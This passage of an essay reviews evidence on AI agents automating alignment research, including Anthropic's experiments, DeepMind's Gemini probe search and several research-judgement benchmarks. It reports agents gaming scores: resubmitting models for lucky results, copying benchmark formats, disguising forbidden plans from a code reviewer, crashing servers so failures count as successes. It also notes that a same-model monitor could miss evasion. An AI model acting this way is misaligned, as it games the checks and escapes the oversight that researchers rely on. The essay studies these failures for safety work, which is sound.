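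The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and reported the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top one would score about 13 points above its true value. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas for each failure, would score about 5 points too high. The geometric mean also puts ideas with only one attempt at a disadvantage, because an idea that works on two benchmarks and slips slightly on a third scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

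The agents' lead also depends on which people they are compared with. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and a team that let its strongest researcher iterate would presumably do better still. Chen and colleagues take the result as a reason to have people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct comparison.

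Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. The team ran 30 searches that each began with one human idea and 30 that began with the agents' own choice, and the two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. However, all the agents had read the same survey of human research, and they were free to abandon the human idea after a fair trial. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the experiment tests whether an agent that already has the literature needs a person to point it in a direction, on a problem where other people have fixed the goal, rather than whether human ideas help.

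### What the checks missed

A method counted as successful only if it left the model's other abilities intact, but the check for this was weak. The team tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following with 200 to 300 questions each. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a method could lower a score by roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

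Some of the winners came close to that limit. Scores on instruction-following fell for all ten failures, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, the odds of ten drops in ten would be about 1 in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, because the ten failures share five target models, but the pattern suggests that safety training reduced these models' abilities somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

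A monitoring model also searched the agents' full records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed its code. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

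The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, and it relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor could be much less useful against a future agent that did try.

The paper's later version is more cautious. Its title is now *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, without the word "reliably". In the abstract, the August wording "while preserving general capability" is now "largely preserving", and the human proposals are described as one-shot methods. The August introduction claimed that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The new version refers to pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, which is more accurate because people chose those benchmarks and language models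 grade some of them. The main results are the same, but the claim is now limited to failures that people already know how to describe and measure.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In practice, a company would want today's model to help align its successor. To test this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic usually gives. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. It could create training data but not new training methods, and it had to improve all ten behaviours at once without making any significantly worse.

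Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

The two percentages are less comparable than they look. Sonnet 5 optimised directly against Petri, the independent test in the main experiment, so selection may have inflated its score. The released model also had to behave well in many situations that these ten behaviours don't cover. The later version of the paper therefore says that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

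Still, this result is more relevant to plans to automate alignment research than the contests with people are. In two and a half days, a model found a small set of examples that substantially changed the measured behaviour of a slightly more capable model. If the gap in ability were much larger, the weaker model might not understand the stronger one's failures well enough to write useful examples, or to notice that the stronger one had learned to pass the audit.

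### The search for Gemini's monitoring probes

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison between people and an automated search, because both produced solutions to the same problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, which takes far less computation than having a second language model read every request. Guarding against misuse by people is not strictly alignment research, but alignment researchers also use probes, for instance to look for signs of deception.

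Existing probes did badly on very long prompts, where hundreds of thousands of words of harmless code can surround a harmful request. Training on long prompts solved most of this but cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for a probe design that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones. They designed several by hand and also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. AlphaEvolve scores each version and shows the model the best ones as examples for the next round. It began with a standard probe and tried about 2,500 designs.

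| Probe | Overall test error | Attacks missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe that AlphaEvolve started from | 3.53% | 87.9% |
| AlphaEvolve's best probe | 2.53% | 4.8% |
| Probe that the researchers designed and selected | 2.64% | 3.0% |
| Standard probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.3% |

Kramár and colleagues estimate that AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the standard probe and the best possible one. Its probe effectively tied with their own, which did better in 51% of the statistical resamples. Like the researchers, AlphaEvolve arrived at the idea of judging a prompt by its most suspicious passages instead of an average over the whole text.

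Matching experts with much less thinking time is a real gain, but the search needed a lot of human work around it. Kramár and colleagues describe building the environment, running a small search, finding out why results on other measures lagged behind the optimised score, and then running a larger search. Part of AlphaEvolve's early progress was probably due to lucky random starting points. In a related search for prompts that get past Gemini's safeguards, the system learned to crash the servers because the scoring counted a missing reply as a success. The team had to find and fix such faults.

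### Can many attempts replace judgement?

Leike expects quantity to make up for some of the taste that models lack. Wen and colleagues, including Leike, go further and suggest that, judging by results alone, it is debatable whether an agent needs taste or just diverse attempts.

An agent with worse judgement than an experienced researcher could still be more likely to find an idea that works, because it can try many more. Suppose each of the researcher's ideas has a 20% chance of success and each of the agent's has a 2% chance. The researcher has time for five ideas and so has a 67% chance of at least one success, while the agent tries 150 and has a 95% chance.

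The agent also needs a reliable way to recognise its successes. Suppose its test passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. The agent's 150 attempts then produce on average 3 real successes and about 7 false ones, so most of the successes it reports are false. The researcher's five attempts produce on average 1 real success and 0.2 false ones. A hidden second test with the same error rate would cut the agent's false successes to about 0.4 if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If they share a flaw, as tests of the same proxy may well do, the second test would remove few of the false successes. More attempts can therefore replace good judgement only where the tests are good, and designing good tests also takes judgement.

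Wen and colleagues have some evidence for their view. Agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so relying on human taste would have ruled out useful work. Results were also much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance than when agents chose as they went along, partly because ideas that sounded principled often failed in practice.

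However, people supplied much of the diversity of ideas in that experiment. Agents that started without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own answers. They still scored almost three times as high as the researchers, but they progressed more slowly than the agents with assigned directions and finished well below them. Choosing nine vague directions takes a researcher little time, but it requires judging where to look, which these agents did not do well on their own.

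In the ten-failure experiment, by contrast, how widely the agents spread their ideas had no relationship with their scores. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique, and scores kept improving as the agents refined it. The results may differ because researchers had already found good approaches to sycophancy, so careful engineering was enough, whereas the older methods for weak-to-strong supervision were poor and the agents needed new ones.

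The agents may also be relying on published research in place of their own judgement. When Chen and colleagues took away the literature survey in the sycophancy task, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Without the shared forum, they closed 17.1% instead of 23.3%. These are single runs, and the two scores for the full setup differ by six points, so some or all of the effect could be chance. If the effect is real, the agents depend partly on judgement that human researchers have already written down, which would help them less on alignment problems with no literature.

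The agents also did more than guess repeatedly. Wen and colleagues contrast them with evolutionary searches that evaluate an idea only by its score. If training fails because of a bad setting, such a search may drop the whole direction, while an agent can read the logs, fix the setting and try again. This judgement about experiments probably draws on the same skills as debugging code, but it does not extend to deciding what the score should measure.

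### Building the tests

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. This fits their own experiments, in which agents exploited two of the three tests despite the team's hard work to make them resistant to shortcuts. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand, and they needed several benchmarks for each failure. The headline comparisons include the hours spent on methods but not the time people spent building tests. By Amdahl's law, if test design took half of a project's time, the project could not go more than twice as fast, however quickly agents found methods.

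People still seem useful at this stage. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents built benchmarks meant to be difficult for other models. Specific human feedback on the proposals raised scores by 28 to 46.5 points in all six pairings of benchmark and test model, and human direction also helped when the agents stopped making progress. By contrast, human ideas made no difference to the ten-failure agents, possibly because those agents received a fixed target, while these had to decide what was worth testing. This explanation also fits METR's finding that its staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. But a benchmark's difficulty can be measured, while an evaluation that shows whether a model is honest is harder to recognise.

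Anthropic hopes that the weak-to-strong research could eventually produce methods that work across many subjects. People could then use them to train models to judge fuzzier things, such as whether a research project is well scoped. The methods found so far don't transfer dependably between chat, mathematics and code. Any such methods would also have to work on the hard-to-supervise tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues.

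No outside team appears to have published a full rerun of either Anthropic experiment, although Anthropic has released the code for both. The closest independent evidence comes from Arcadia Impact, which ran its own automated alignment projects. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three of them. Each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often came away with wrong or biased impressions. The models sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would. The scores often didn't measure what the research question was about, and the models misunderstood the question too.

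Arcadia had a much worse experience reading results than Wen and colleagues, who found checking fairly quick. The two groups were probably checking different things. Wen and colleagues examined a few winning methods that had a trusted score, while Arcadia's researchers tried to reconstruct what happened over whole runs. An alignment team would need to do both, because a method's score shows that it worked on the test, but the record of the run may be the only evidence of how it got that score.

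Chen and colleagues also expect the tests to become slower. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train and the benchmarks were quick to run. Some serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and may be so rare that researchers need many long runs to see one. Others may be so new that no benchmark exists. In those cases, agents could still write code quickly but might wait days for each result. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

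## Tests of research judgement and open-ended research

In the scored experiments, people had already chosen the problem and how to measure progress. Other tests leave more of the decisions to the model, such as which project to spend the next few months on, which experiment to run next and when to give up. These decisions are difficult to grade. Some tests compare the model's choices with measured experimental results, and others with researchers' opinions.

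### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether coding skill carries over to alignment judgement. In this benchmark, a model sees two proposals for AI safety projects and has to pick the one that experienced safety researchers preferred. The honesty team faces the same choice before it starts. The test involves no code, so a model can't make up for poor judgement with good engineering.

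Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted each one, such as why a defence that scores well in tests fails against new attacks after release. The team added some questions and kept 45 in total. The same model then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic filtering reduced these to 135 proposals, three per question. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human ones.

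Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). For each question, four of them rated the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, raters from different pairs had the same preference 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussions, they still agreed only about 50% of the time overall, but 68% of the time where the rater reported strong confidence.

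The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs where a rater was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, which left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, leaving 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In 74 of these 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions.

To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared each label with scores from raters who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. The scores agreed with the label on 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. This figure could have ranged from 70% to 82%, depending on which surplus pairs the team dropped.

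Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60%. The other 18 scored about 41% or higher, and none was statistically distinguishable from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs drawn from different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same set-up, the model must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, well below chance. Baig and colleagues say models do badly on those pairs because they dwell on how well a proposal answers its question, which the instructions told both raters and models not to do. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Some of the shortfall is therefore a failure to follow instructions, which developers may find easier to fix than poor taste.

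### How much 92 pairs can show

Fable 5's score of 60% on 92 pairs does not clearly show skill. If the pairs were independent, guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points, so Fable 5 is 1.9 standard errors above chance. But the best of 19 guessing models would also score about 60% by luck. Two other findings suggest that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, with a similar rise when it rated proposals one at a time, and its 69% on 74 pairs is more than three standard errors above chance. The pairs share proposals, however, so the real uncertainty is larger than these figures imply.

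TASTE is also too small to show gradual improvement, so it could miss real progress from one model to the next. It would take about 194 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a true accuracy of 60% from one that guesses at random.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the human raters could discuss their judgements but the models could not. One of the researchers accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. Another commenter calculated that raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. These objections weaken the comparison with people more than they weaken the finding that most models perform near chance.

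Opus 4.6 wrote all of the proposals, and only 8 of the 50 earned a score of 4 or 5 from the rater who set the label, so the test mostly separates weak ideas from middling ones. One rater also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model that disagreed with that person's taste would do badly even if its own taste were good.

Most importantly, the labels record what researchers prefer, and nobody has run the projects to see which ones succeed. Baig and colleagues studied the raters' discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave. Experiments could settle some of these disagreements, and might prove either side wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about mistakes that researchers share, and a model that repeated those mistakes would score well on a benchmark built on agreement.

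Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that judgement comes automatically with coding skill. Models that can do much of an engineer's work barely beat guessing on the choices where safety researchers are confident and mostly agree.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the whole research process, from question to conclusion, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question, from a UK AI Security Institute paper, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables has shifted from the data it started with.

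An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

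The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the table paper 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

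The agents did produce some findings that interested the reviewers. In earlier work, training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers made it misbehave more widely. The persona agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. An alignment team might want to follow up on this result, even though the paper reporting it was poor.

### Engineering failures and judgement failures

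Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five recurring problems. The table groups these problems and the one engineering failure by the kind of skill involved, though the boundaries between groups are debatable.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| A bug in the agent software crashed sessions until people patched it | Engineering |
| Data too small or artificial to support the conclusion | Judgement |
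| Criticism answered with caveats instead of a better experiment | Judgement |
| No fresh start after the main ideas failed | Judgement |
| More than half of the model budget unspent | Planning |
| Papers over the page limit and rules on exploration ignored | Following instructions |

Better coding would not have fixed the judgement failures. The agents had enough computing power for larger experiments and had shown they could run them. AI reviewers of their drafts also raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents gave major and minor objections similar weight and softened their claims without changing the research.

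The agent's own reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds. This seems to support the old belief that evaluating research is easier than producing it, but only weakly, because both final papers deserved rejection. The reviewer may have recognised bad research, or it might have rejected good research as well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the first set-up had caused the failures. Sol did better in finding a real dataset with a natural shift, but it again ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Sol has one of the best scores on PostTrainBench, so a high score for post-training engineering did not prevent these failures.

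Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions themselves. No person attempted either question in six days on the same budget, so the study can't show how much of the failure came from the time limit. The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they released reviews and logs so others can check their interpretation.

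The result is also compatible with a large gain for a supervised team. A researcher who checked on the persona agent after five hours could have told it, in perhaps ten minutes, to use better data and try its other two methods, and the agent would have done the work. But the researcher would have had to notice that it needed this advice, even though the agent would have reported that the work was proceeding normally.

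### Designing experiments for a fixed goal

Models do much better when the goal is clear and they only have to decide how to reach it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this part of judgement separately from coding. The model under test describes experiments in words and reads the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

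Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks under the same limits and with the same coding agent, and the best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by its compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of processor time to reach a result and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

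The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of the final result, ignoring computing time, doubled every 14.6 months, without accelerating. A model can therefore get much faster at matching an expert's results without going far beyond them.

The strongest human experts measured how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. But Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the honesty project, the same habit could lead to a chance fall in contradictions being reported as a finding.

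Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most combined or tuned published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the lack of new components reflects the limits of 40 hours on one processor more than a gap between people and models.

In perhaps the most relevant experiment for alignment, models worked on four tasks where they were told that a score existed but not how it worked, so they had to build their own measure of progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts did not attempt this version. But alignment researchers usually lack a trusted metric, and a model that loses half its efficiency without one would help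 them much less than its headline score suggests.

### Predicting results before running them

A researcher with good intuition can skip experiments that won't work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this intuition in models by asking which of two research ideas would score better. Off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. A system built for the task was right about 64% of the time, more often than human experts.

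Newer models have some of this intuition. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested 288 changes that models had proposed to existing machine-learning programs, and asked five models to predict the resulting scores. Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the real changes, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated.

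Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 is high enough to be useful for choosing experiments. If predictions and results follow a simple bell-curve distribution, the idea a model ranks first delivers on average √R² of the gain from the best idea available, which is 70% for Opus 5.5. A team with a hundred candidate experiments and time for one would, on average, get most of the possible gain by running the model's first choice. For Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, the figure is 36%.

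The test was easier than research in some ways. The models saw the current program, its score and the exact change to the code, and half of the ideas came from prompts asking for a change that would make the score worse. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. All five models underestimated how much the scores would change, so they would tend to underrate very good ideas.

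Developers can train models to predict experimental outcomes because every finished experiment has a known result. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) draws 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for this purpose. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained on past runs predicted program outcomes better than two strong general coding models. Alignment has fewer leaderboards, and its hardest questions have no outcomes to train on.

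### Proposing the next experiment

Models are worse at choosing among their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for five small follow-up experiments on each. The models ranked their proposals and forecast the results, and a separate agent then attempted all 415. Model auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. But a model's top-ranked proposal was not measurably better than the one it had written first. The reading and searching a model had done beforehand did not measurably improve its forecasts, which were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy that had read only the paper and the proposals.

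*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split on a larger scale. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. The models took up the tasks and methods research communities were working on, but rarely proposed the concrete approaches those communities went on to pursue. In a blind review, experts marked the models' proposals down most for their chances of success and least for presentation. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests they were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

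*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* shows a model the main finding of an alignment paper and gives it up to 64 attempts to guess the supporting experiments, which are hidden. Across four papers with 36 hidden findings, GPT-5.5 did best, recovering 21.0 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 19.0, the newer Fable 5 recovered 16.2 and Opus 4.8 recovered 14.2. The smallest models did worst, but among the larger ones, newer or stronger models were not reliably better.

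Results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models recovered every hidden finding of one paper but only 2 of 7 in another, where most of the hidden experiments concerned a technique that the main finding gave little reason to think of. The test gives no credit for good experiments that the human authors didn't run, and another researcher commented that there were too few papers and samples to trust the comparison between models. Still, the results show no sign that skill at planning alignment experiments has risen with general ability.

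### Do judgement scores rise with coding scores?

Few studies test the same models on both research judgement and coding, so the comparison has to be indirect. TasteVal comes closest, because Jaffe and Sherburn plotted its results against Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, including coding ones.

| Test | Standard for a right answer | Pattern across models |
|---|---|---|
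| TasteVal, designing experiments | Measured score and computing time | Doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index since December 2025 |
| TasteVal, predicting results | Measured score | Steady but slow improvement since 2024 |
| Autocompleting safety papers | What the authors did | Small models worst, no clear gain from newer large ones |
| TASTE | Researchers' preferences | Near chance for all but Fable 5 |

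Judgement about how to reach a measurable goal seems to improve with general ability. The index explains about 95% of the variation in TasteVal's multiplier, on a logarithmic scale and with separate trends before and after December 2025. Models are improving more slowly at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models' forecasts with a simple guess that the last score would repeat, and with the best accuracy that random variation allows. The best models have closed half of the gap between the two, and if the trend continues, they will not close 90% of it until around 2030.

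The tests that use human choices show no such trend. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than Opus 4.6 on PostTrainBench, but on TASTE both scored within the range expected from guessing. One explanation is that training on checkable work teaches little about choosing a research direction. Another is that researchers' preferences are too noisy, and 92 pairs too few, to detect a real improvement.

Evidence from outside safety research favours a mixture of the two. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers cast more than 6,000 votes comparing research proposals, and 14 models acting as judges matched the experts' overall preference between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time. Models can predict some human preferences between research ideas, though not reliably enough to replace the experts. These figures are higher than those on the safety benchmark, but this doesn't prove that safety proposals are harder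 to judge, because the two benchmarks chose their pairs differently.

A larger version of TASTE, scored on several generations of models, would show more clearly whether their judgement is improving. But it would measure transfer only as long as developers kept it out of training. One commenter on the benchmark pointed out that Anthropic could use it to improve its models' general research taste. The TASTE researcher who replied expected laboratories to choose training methods partly by such scores, and was unsure whether taste learned on checkable problems would carry over to problems nobody can check.
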